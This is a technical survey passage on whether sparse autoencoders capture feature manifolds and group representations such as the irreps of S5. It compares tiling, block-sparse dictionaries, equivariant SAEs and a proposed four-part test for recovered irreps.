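| Sphere | 2 | about 410 | about 1,650 | 6 |
| Rotation matrices in three dimensions | 3 | about 15,000 | about 119,000 | 18 |

The last column gives the alternative to tiling, a fixed set of axes that reconstructs every point exactly but has more atoms active at once. The exponent k is the dimension of the orbit, not of the irrep.

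For permutations of ten objects, the "i goes to j" code needs 100 atoms, ten of which are active at a time, with a total activation of 9. The lookup table needs 3,628,800 atoms, but only one is active at a time, with an activation of 3.

### Does tiling crowd out other features?

In a large model, atoms that tile one feature are not available for others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating atoms. ("Manifold" is the usual term for a smooth curved shape such as a circle or sphere.) They assume that each atom serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ atoms, the total loss is

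p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. The best allocation minimises this sum for a fixed total number of atoms N.

For a one-dimensional feature that is simply on or off, the first atom removes nearly all the loss and further atoms add nothing. An SAE would then learn the N most common features, one atom each. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as the atoms divide it more finely. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that each feature's loss falls as n^−β. They derive two cases:

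- If α < β, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of atoms that find something new shrinks towards zero.

In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million atoms recovered only 3 million features because it used almost all of its other atoms to represent the manifold.

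To measure β, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On a circle, the loss stopped improving after dozens of atoms. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05 for spheres of dimension six to eight. If real features had this geometry, any α above 0.05 would cause the problem.

The result changed when the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving once the autoencoder had about twice as many atoms as the subspace has dimensions, which probably means it used one positive and one negative atom per axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence against a problem in practice, because real features usually vary in intensity.

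The S5 codes suggest why length matters. A ReLU encoder turns an atom on when the activation's inner product with a fixed vector exceeds a fixed threshold. For the 25-atom code, the threshold can be zero, because a permutation's vector, at any length, has a positive inner product with its own five atoms and a negative one with the other 20. In the lookup table, each permutation also has a positive inner product with the atoms of its ten nearest neighbours. A threshold that keeps those atoms off at one length is too low at a large enough length. A ReLU encoder can therefore implement the lookup table only if all the points have nearly the same length. An encoder that keeps the k largest coefficients (a TopK SAE) compares atoms with each other, so it can use the lookup table at any length. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, 2025) argues that an SAE's design determines which concepts it can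 reveal.

The same allocation model gives a rough estimate of how much an SAE with other features to learn would gain from using more atoms for S5. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, going from 25 to 120 atoms lowers the loss by about 0.19 each time a permutation occurs, or 0.002 per extra atom. Using one atom for a new on-or-off feature of length one lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The SAE should therefore use an extra atom for the new feature unless that feature is roughly 450 times rarer than the permutation feature. This makes the 120-atom lookup table the natural outcome for a small network that only multiplies permutations, while a large model with many other features is more likely to end up with the 25 atoms.

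Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have the problem, since α and β are both unknown. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from firing rates in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Those rates follow power laws in rank, with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, which is outside the range they assume and on the side of the threshold where the problem does not arise. A more speculative estimate, based on how the loss of language models falls with size, puts α at 0.07 to 0.34.

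They also looked for tiling directly. If many atoms tile one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms should point in nearly the same direction. Some Gemma Scope SAEs had only 10 to 100 atoms with a neighbour at cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens of text. In an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

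This test suits continuous manifolds but would miss S5, because the closest atoms have cosine 1/2 in the S5 lookup table and 1/16 in the 25-atom code.

### Spheres, tori and Möbius strips

Michaud and colleagues trained their toy SAEs on one shape at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, mixed many shapes and asked which of three things an SAE does with each:

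- **Capture:** a small fixed group of atoms, no more than the dimension of the subspace, rebuilds every point on the shape.
- **Shattering:** the shape is divided among many atoms, each active on its own small region.
- **Dilution:** many atoms have overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Their test data contained eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 in all, and placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of a few randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. The evaluation data combined four shapes per point. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms. For each shape, they selected a few atoms and measured how much of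 the shape's variance those atoms could reconstruct.

The SAE captured shapes best with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms and the SAE shattered them. With more, several redundant atoms fired for each point and the code became diluted. The best setting was still a compromise, because four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, more than four active atoms can cover. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, presents the same tests for a general audience in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*

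The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on the activations of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the researchers analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The concepts they studied included temperatures, ages, colours, years and days of the week. For each concept, they added atoms one by one, each time choosing the atom that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the dimension of the concept's subspace, which indicates dilution.

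Their definition of capture makes some of this gap unavoidable. Combinations of k atoms with non-negative coefficients cover only a cone, so capturing a shape centred on the origin in k dimensions takes at least k + 1 atoms. But this accounts for only one extra atom, and the plateau comes well beyond k.

The individual atoms were often easy to interpret. Some atoms for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire reports one atom labelled as cold weather and its effects and another for extreme heat. Each label describes a region correctly, but no single label describes the line along which temperature varies. SAEs of different designs also learned different atoms for the same concept, but arranged the concept's points very similarly in their codes. This fits the table of S5 codes,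 where several dictionaries describe the same 120 points exactly.

S5 also shows a weakness in the three categories. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish them by whether pairs of atoms tend to fire together or exclude each other. All pairs fire together in capture, while all pairs exclude each other in shattering, as in the S5 lookup table. Mixed relations indicate dilution, which the researchers consider the biggest problem for interpretation because it has no coherent organisation. But the 25-atom code also has mixed relations. Of its 300 pairs of atoms, 100 exclude each other because they share an object or a destination, and the other 200 can fire together. This code is perfectly organised, so mixed relations alone do not show that a code lacks structure.

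### Finding the atoms that belong together

If a feature is spread over many atoms, a researcher can try to regroup them afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions. In a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, one of them recalls making plots for 500 clusters from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. In Mistral, only the days of the week and the months of the year looked clearly interesting. The researchers had also tried grouping atoms by how often they fired together, but found no interesting clusters.

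Bhalla and colleagues found the opposite. Similarity of direction did not separate the atoms for colours, days and temperatures, but two measures based on joint firing did. The first was the probability that one atom fires given that another does. The second came from an Ising model, a statistical model that estimates the direct interaction between two atoms after accounting for all the others. The comparison used only three atoms for each of three concepts, so it does not settle which method is better in general. The two studies also used different models and different measures of joint firing.

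For S5, the better way to group atoms depends on the code. The 25 atoms are nearly perpendicular or point partly away from each other, so a search for similar directions would not group them. They can be grouped by their activations instead, because exactly one of the five atoms for each object is active on any input. In the lookup table, a search for similar directions links permutations that differ by one swap, and chains of these links connect all 120.

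An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

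The same researchers trained restricted SAEs on language models. The atoms of these SAEs had to stay close to random starting directions, or their directions or encoder weights stayed fixed at random values. The restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. All the true features in the artificial data were one-dimensional, so the failure does not depend on manifolds.

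### No one has tested the S5 prediction

No published study appears to have trained an SAE on a network that multiplies the elements of a non-abelian group. Jeong and colleagues and Sivasankar both examined S5 networks in the group's own coordinates, but neither reports training an SAE. The S5 codes are therefore predicted from geometry, and the experiments on circles, spheres and language models support that prediction only indirectly.

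A few studies come close to answering this question. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained an SAE on a language model's internal vectors for the numbers 0 to 500 and for words from ordered lists, such as days and months. The study looked for features that depend on a number's last digit. Last digits form a cyclic group, whose real irreps have at most two dimensions. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies networks whose data have symmetries, including images of galaxies. The group acts on the inputs, and the network does not have to compute products of group elements.

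*Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained a network on S4, but encouraged sparsity in the network's own weights instead of adding an SAE. The researchers tried to fit the learned embedding as a linear function of a three-dimensional irrep's matrices. The fitting error never fell below 0.56 in 100 attempts. They concluded that some nonlinearity was involved and suggested that the network might combine several representations.

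The second explanation is enough by itself to account for the failed fit. The matrix entries of all the irreps together form a basis for the functions on the group, so any embedding of S4 is a linear function of them. The failed fit shows only that the embedding does not lie entirely in the one block the researchers tried. But it also suggests that pressure towards sparsity can produce something other than a single clean irrep, so there is reason for caution about what an SAE would find.

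### Codes spread over many neurons

The worked codes concern single permutations. The hidden layer responds to pairs, and there it is less obvious that sparse atoms exist. A comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* raises this objection with a network for modular addition known as the pizza model. Its neurons together approximate the integral

∫ |cos(s/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos s,

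taken over a full circle of angles φ, where s is the angle for the sum of the two inputs. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. No neuron means anything alone, and the geometry of the layer is almost completely fixed, apart from the order of the neurons and two overall scales. The commenter asks what an SAE could even find in such a layer.

Nobody in the discussion replies directly, but another comment gives a partial answer. If a layer has only finitely many possible vectors, as the first layer of a language model does, an SAE with more atoms than vectors can reconstruct them all by learning one atom for each. The vectors still have structure that the list of atoms does not explain. A finite task therefore always has sparse atoms, but we may learn nothing about the computation from them.

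An SAE can still find a code that is spread over many neurons, because its atoms can point in any direction and need not line up with neurons. For evenly spaced neurons that compute the absolute value above, about 95% of the variance around the mean lies in a single plane, where the points trace a circle as s varies. An SAE would find that circle and could tile it or use a few fixed axes. As with any circle, though, there are no preferred directions to serve as atoms.

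The ρ-set circuit for S5 is easier in this respect. It has 25 neurons for the standard representation, and with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), every pair of inputs activates exactly ten of them. The neurons are already an exact dictionary, with a total activation of 40. A lookup table would lower the total activation to about 14, but it would need an atom for each of the 14,400 input pairs.

An SAE of moderate size might therefore just return the neurons. These neurons only rule out statements of the form "the product sends i to j", and atoms that directly confirm such statements would be harder to find. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, most of the variance in the standard neurons comes from the two inputs separately, so an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error much more by encoding the inputs than by encoding their product.

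## Can a dictionary be built whose unit is the whole subspace?

An ordinary SAE would describe the standard representation of S5 with separate atoms and leave out the rule that connects them. Researchers have tried to recover such connections by grouping an SAE's atoms after training, by training dictionaries made of blocks of directions, and by building a known symmetry into the SAE. Anyone who knows the group can also skip the dictionary and project activations directly onto the matrix-entry blocks. The dictionary methods come from research on language and vision models, so what they would do on S5 has to be calculated.

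### Grouping atoms after training

Engels and colleagues look for atoms that point in similar directions. They expect a large SAE to tile a circle, because with only two atoms in its plane most points would need both at once. Neighbouring tiles then have high cosine similarity. For the language model Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 atoms, the procedure was:

1. Link each atom to the two atoms most similar to it.
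2. Delete every link with a cosine below 0.5.
3. Treat each set of atoms that is still connected as a cluster.
4. Rebuild the model's activations from the atoms of one cluster alone, skipping activations on which none of them fires.
5. Plot the result along its principal components, or score it with the separability and mixture indices.

For GPT-2 small they instead used spectral clustering, a standard method that splits a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. They divided about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 groups.

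GPT-2 had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. Mistral had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component varied with intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. When the researchers ranked GPT-2's clusters by the two indices combined, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

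They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about chance, so a model can contain a circle without being able to calculate with it. In the two larger models, they fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

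Edits using the weekday plane found by clustering also worked. The researchers scored each edit by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so lower scores are better. In layer 8 of Mistral, the clustered plane scored −2.01 and a plane fitted to the task scored −2.58. When they applied both layer-8 planes in layer 6, the clustered plane scored −2.32, while the fitted one had no effect (0.03).

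### Similar directions are the wrong cue for S5

Any two of the five simplex atoms have a cosine of −1/4, and no two atoms of the 25-atom code have a cosine above 1/16, so Step 2 would delete every link in both codes and leave each atom on its own. The 120-atom lookup table is borderline because its closest atoms have a cosine of exactly 1/2, so small errors in the learned atoms would determine which links remain.

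A lower threshold doesn't help much. In Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. Among 65,536 random atoms, about two would have a cosine above 1/16 with any given atom, so the links within the 25-atom code would not stand out from chance links. Engels and colleagues also found that a threshold set too low merges all the atoms into one cluster.

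Spectral clustering may do even worse. The researchers used "angular similarity" for GPT-2 but didn't give a formula. If it is the usual measure, one minus the angle divided by 180°, perpendicular atoms score 0.50 and two simplex atoms score 0.42. Atoms of the same irrep would then score as less similar than atoms of unrelated features.

Engels and colleagues don't discuss negative similarities. One fix would be to use the absolute value of the cosine, since −1/4 is sixteen standard deviations from zero for random directions in Mistral's activation space. With a threshold of about 0.2, the five simplex atoms would all link to each other. The 25 atoms would also form one connected group, because any two that share an object or a destination have cosine −1/4. But real atoms are not random, and a threshold this low could join many unrelated ones.

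The researchers suggest linking atoms by their cosine or their Jaccard similarity, whichever is larger. The Jaccard similarity of two atoms is the number of inputs on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. In the 25-atom code, two atoms that can fire together have a Jaccard similarity of 1/7, which is high enough to notice. The similarity is zero for any two of the five atoms that encode the place of object 5, because they never fire together.

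### Blocks that switch on as a unit

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the group of directions part of the dictionary from the start. Their SASA model has K blocks of r directions each. For an activation h, block k computes a list of r numbers,

pₖ = Eₖh,

where Eₖ is a learned matrix. The model keeps the s blocks whose lists have the greatest length, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the activation as the sum of Dₖpₖ over the blocks it kept. The training loss is

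‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum over all blocks of the singular values of DₖEₖ),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The penalty pushes small singular values towards zero, so a block can use fewer than r dimensions. Inside an active block, the coordinates can be positive or negative and carry no sparsity penalty of their own.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a recovery guarantee for a single feature whose points are uniformly distributed over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If only one block may be active, r is at least d, and λ is between 0 and t²/d, then every solution that minimizes the loss uses the same block for almost every point, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. They leave open the case of several features at once.

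An orbit of S5 is not a sphere, but the conclusion still holds for the five-point simplex when λ is small. The penalty for perfect reconstruction is then about λ for each dimension the blocks use. One block for all five points uses four dimensions. Dividing the points between blocks always uses five, because any four of the points are linearly independent. A 4–1 split uses 4 + 1 dimensions, and a 3–2 split uses 3 + 2.

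For some other irreps, the loss is the same whether the subspace is kept as one block or split into smaller ones. For example, the corners of an octahedron form an orbit under a three-dimensional irrep of S4, and they lie on three perpendicular axes. One three-dimensional block has exactly the same loss as three one-dimensional blocks, even though the group maps each axis to the others.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 blocks active at a time. They compared it with three kinds of SAE with the same number of directions and active coordinates. To test whether a block holds a whole concept, they picked the block that best detected a family such as weekdays and used its six coordinates to predict which member was present. Averaged over ten families, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for up to six directions from the best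 SAE. SASA reconstructed activations slightly less well, and its blocks were a little harder to describe in words, scoring 83.2% on an automated test, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the SAEs.

In Mistral, a single block represented the twelve months as a ring in calendar order. Removing that block's subspace from an activation lowered the probability that the model would name a month next from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace changed nothing. This shows that the subspace matters for naming months, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the months' positions within it.

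### Three designs for vision models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed block-sparse dictionaries for vision models. They start from the assumption that an activation is a sum of points from a few curved shapes, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and compare three designs:

- **Vanilla:** the encoder and decoder are separate, and the k blocks with the largest norms stay on.
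- **Grassmannian:** the directions in a block are perpendicular and have length one, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder times one learned scale.
- **Group lasso:** every block's norm shrinks by a fixed amount θ, and blocks with a norm below θ switch off.

All three designs select blocks by their norm alone, so rotating the axes within a block doesn't affect which blocks are selected. This suits an irrep, which has no preferred axes. If the group's matrices preserve lengths and the block's axes are perpendicular, multiplying by a group element changes the coordinates inside a block but not its norm. We can then use the norm to detect the feature and the coordinates to identify which element it holds.

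On artificial sums of circles, spheres, tori and other shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of its shape, out of a possible 99%. Single atoms of an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. Two earlier methods with multidimensional units recovered 71% and 38%. The weaker one assigns each activation to one subspace instead of adding several, so it fails whenever two features are present together, as they always are in a network that uses both the sign and the standard representation.

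Fel and colleagues chose a block size for real activations by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Using blocks reduces the bits needed for the list. With 4,096 blocks of four directions, naming eight active blocks takes about 81 bits, compared with about 330 for naming any 32 of the 16,384 individual directions. For DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 directions used about three on average, measured by stable rank (the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction).

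### How large a block does an irrep need?

Whether a block can hold the whole subspace depends on how many copies of the irrep the layer holds. For an irrep of dimension d, a single copy needs a block of size d, and the full matrix ρ(x) needs d². The irreps of S5 with dimension above one need 4 to 6 directions for a single copy and 16 to 36 for the full matrix. The blocks that suit DINOv3 would therefore fit one copy of a four-dimensional irrep but not its full matrix.

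Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with a TopK SAE that had the same number of active coordinates, using artificial data made by summing four features at a time from a set of 256. The features had dimensions from 1 to 16, which happen to include both sizes for the standard representation.

| Dictionary | Active coordinates | Units per 4-dimensional feature | Units per 16-dimensional feature | Variance explained, 4 and 16 dimensions |
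|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 64 | 8.1 atoms | 31.8 atoms | 98.1%, 92.6% |
| TopK SAE | 32 | 8.0 atoms | 646.8 atoms | 98.5%, 47.1% |
| SASA, blocks of 16 | 64 | 1.0 block | 1.2 blocks | 98.9%, 95.6% |
| SASA, blocks of 8 | 32 | 1.0 block | 2.1 blocks | 96.0%, 83.0% |

Blocks that are too small split a feature into pieces, though far fewer than an SAE does. For S5, four blocks of size four could each hold one column of ρ(x), which would be a proper copy of the irrep. But all four blocks would be active on every input, and rotating the 16 dimensions to mix them would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The reconstruction error would therefore be the same whether the blocks held the columns or four arbitrary subspaces that the group does not preserve.

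Blocks that are too large can merge different irreps. The main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues uses the sign and the standard representation on every input, so a block of 17 directions could hold both and count as one active block instead of two. SASA's penalty would not prevent this, because the penalty for perpendicular subspaces is the same whether or not they share a block. The penalty also finds the true dimension only roughly. In a test with blocks of ten directions, it lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones.

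In practice, single blocks have merged several structures. One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Fel and colleagues found that a block of 16 directions in the image classifier Inception-v1 represented the orientation of curves. As a curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution went round one plane once, a second plane twice and a third plane three times. These planes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Under rotations of the curve, each plane is a separate irrep, so the block contained at least three irreps. Statistically, the block is one feature, because the same angle determines the position in every plane.

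For finding irreps, blocks that are too large are probably better than blocks that are too small. Once we know how the group acts on a block, we can calculate how it splits into irreps, whereas arbitrary slices must first be matched and joined. An irrep should also be easy to notice because, if all group elements are equally common, its variance is the same in every direction. The stable rank of the standard representation's full block would be 16, not three.

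### Does a finite set of points need a block?

Two of the main arguments for blocks are weak for finite groups. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if an SAE may use only k atoms at a time for a d-dimensional feature, with k below d, the number of atoms it needs grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where ε is the largest error allowed. With four dimensions and one active atom, halving the error multiplies this bound by eight. But the theorem assumes that the points fill a patch of the sphere. S5 has at most 120 points in any orbit, and 120 atoms represent them with no error at all.

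The lookup table even needs fewer bits than a block. Naming one of 120 atoms takes 6.9 bits, while a block for the full matrix has 16 coordinates, which take 16 bits at one bit each. For the position of object 5, naming one of five atoms takes 2.3 bits, while a block has four coordinates, which take four bits at the same precision.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary atoms can also be stable units. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this stability under conditions that the five atoms for the place of object 5 satisfy but the 25-atom code does not. Because the 25-atom code uses five atoms at a time, the theory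 requires any ten of its atoms to be far from linearly dependent, but the five atoms for a single object sum to zero.

The case for a block in S5 therefore depends on how the points move under multiplication. A method based only on which activations occur does not have this information.

### Building a known symmetry into the dictionary

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* uses the movement directly. The researchers chose a group of transformations of the input images and trained an SAE to give every transformed version of an image the same code, which decodes to the activation for one standard version. Separately, they fitted a matrix M for the basic rotation and, where needed, a matrix R for a flip, so that

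MᵖRᵠ · (activation for the standard image) ≈ activation for the image after q flips and p rotations.

The experiments covered two groups. C4 consists of the four quarter turns and is abelian. D4 adds flips, which gives the eight symmetries of a square, and is non-abelian. D4 has four one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep, so the experiments involve no irrep of dimension three or more.

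In five vision models, the fitted matrices explained between 88% and 99.8% of the variance in the transformed activations. Predicting no change explained between 18% and 95%, so rotation changed the activations of some models very little. Classifiers trained on the new SAEs were generally more accurate than those trained on ordinary SAEs, even where the new ones reconstructed activations less well.

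The method would need changes for S5. Every element of C4 or D4 is a power of one generator times a power of another. No permutation in S5 has order above six, so products of this form cover at most 36 of the 120 elements. The researchers note that one can add more matrices. A more basic problem is that left multiplication can turn any permutation into any other, so if the input is a single permutation, a code that ignores left multiplication must be the same for all 120 inputs. The SAE would learn one constant vector, and everything of interest would be in the fitted matrices.

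### Projecting when the group is known

If we know the group and which element each input stands for, we can find an irrep's share of the activations without any training. We treat each neuron's activation as a function f on the group, averaging over inputs with the same product if necessary, and compute

(Pf)(g) = (d/|G|) · Σ χ(h) f(h⁻¹g),

where the sum runs over all elements h, |G| is the number of elements and χ is the character, here for an irrep of real type. For the standard representation of S5, d/|G| is 4/120. The formula keeps the part of f in the irrep's matrix-entry block and removes the rest. Chughtai and colleagues made this kind of projection for weights and Sivasankar for activations.

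Projection requires no choice of block size and no random initialization. It also separates irreps that always occur together, which training a block-sparse dictionary does not encourage. But it can't be used to discover an unknown group, and in a language model we rarely know which group to try or how to label the inputs with its elements.

A large share in one block also doesn't prove that the layer holds the whole subspace, since even a single neuron can lie entirely in the block. The group can act on a layer's projected activations as the irrep does only if they span at least d dimensions. For irreps of real type, the number of dimensions must also be a multiple of d.

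### A test for an irrep in a recovered subspace

Suppose a dictionary returns a subspace, and we suspect that it carries an irrep of S5. Let z(x) be the coordinates of the activation for permutation x in that subspace, after subtracting the mean. The test has four parts:

1. For each permutation h, fit a matrix T(h) such that T(h)z(x) ≈ z(hx) for every x.
2. Check that T(g)T(h) ≈ T(gh).
3. Check that no smaller nonzero subspace is invariant under all the matrices.
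4. Replace z(x) with T(h)z(x) inside the network and check that it answers as if the input had been hx.

The fit in part 1 means little if the subspace is too large. If the activations for all 120 permutations are linearly independent, some matrix will fit any rearrangement of them perfectly. A useful control is to assign the permutations to the activations at random and fit again. In a subspace of 4 or 16 dimensions, a matrix should fit the random assignment badly.

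Part 2 adds nothing if every fit is exact and the points span the subspace, because T(g)T(h) and T(gh) then both send z(x) to z(ghx). It becomes a real test if we fit only two matrices, one for the swap (12) and one for a cycle through all five objects. Every permutation is a product of these two, repeated as needed, so we can multiply the fitted matrices to predict all the others and compare the predictions with activations not used in the fit.

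For part 3, we can average the square of the trace of T(g) over the group. The average is 1 for a single irrep of real type, and it doesn't depend on which axes are chosen inside a block. For the standard representation of S5, the squared traces add up to 120 and the group has 120 elements, so the average is 1.

| What the subspace holds | Average squared trace |
|---|---|
| One copy of the standard representation | 1 |
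| Sign and standard together | 2 |
| Full 16-dimensional block, multiplying from the left only | 16 |
| The same five-point simplex, with only the rotations of a five-hour clock | 4 |

The first and last rows can describe the same five points, so the test needs the group as well as the points. The individual traces also identify the irrep.

If the result is larger than 1, the matrices can be used to split the subspace. Averaging χ(g)T(g) over the group and multiplying by d gives the projection onto the part that belongs to one irrep of real type. This would separate the sign and standard representations in a block that had merged them.

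Part 4 needs care for two reasons. First, if T(h) fits well, T(h)z(x) is almost the same vector as z(hx), so the edit hardly differs from copying in the contents of another input. The test is stronger if it uses only matrices predicted from the two generators. Second, the network may also store the same permutation in other irreps, which would conflict with the edited one, so the experimenter has to edit all of them together or set the others to their averages, as Engels and colleagues did with everything outside the circle. Applying the wrong T(h), or a random rotation, gives a baseline.

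Published studies have carried out several of these parts, mostly on subspaces that did not come from a dictionary. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* fitted matrices for the generators of D4 to whole activations, but did not test for irreducibility. It also reports no check that RM equals M³R, the relation that makes D4 non-abelian. Engels and colleagues moved activations around circles, which amounts to part 4 for the cyclic groups of days and months, but they used a circle recovered from an SAE only for weekdays in Mistral. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices of the standard representation from S5 networks by projecting onto a known irrep, and showed that the networks depend on that subspace.

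Zhang and Li came closest for a three-dimensional irrep, because they checked how group elements rotate the subspace in their A5 networks and edited it. But they found the subspace by averaging over cosets of a known group, and their edit copied existing contents instead of applying a matrix. None of the studies discussed here applied all four parts to a subspace found with a dictionary.
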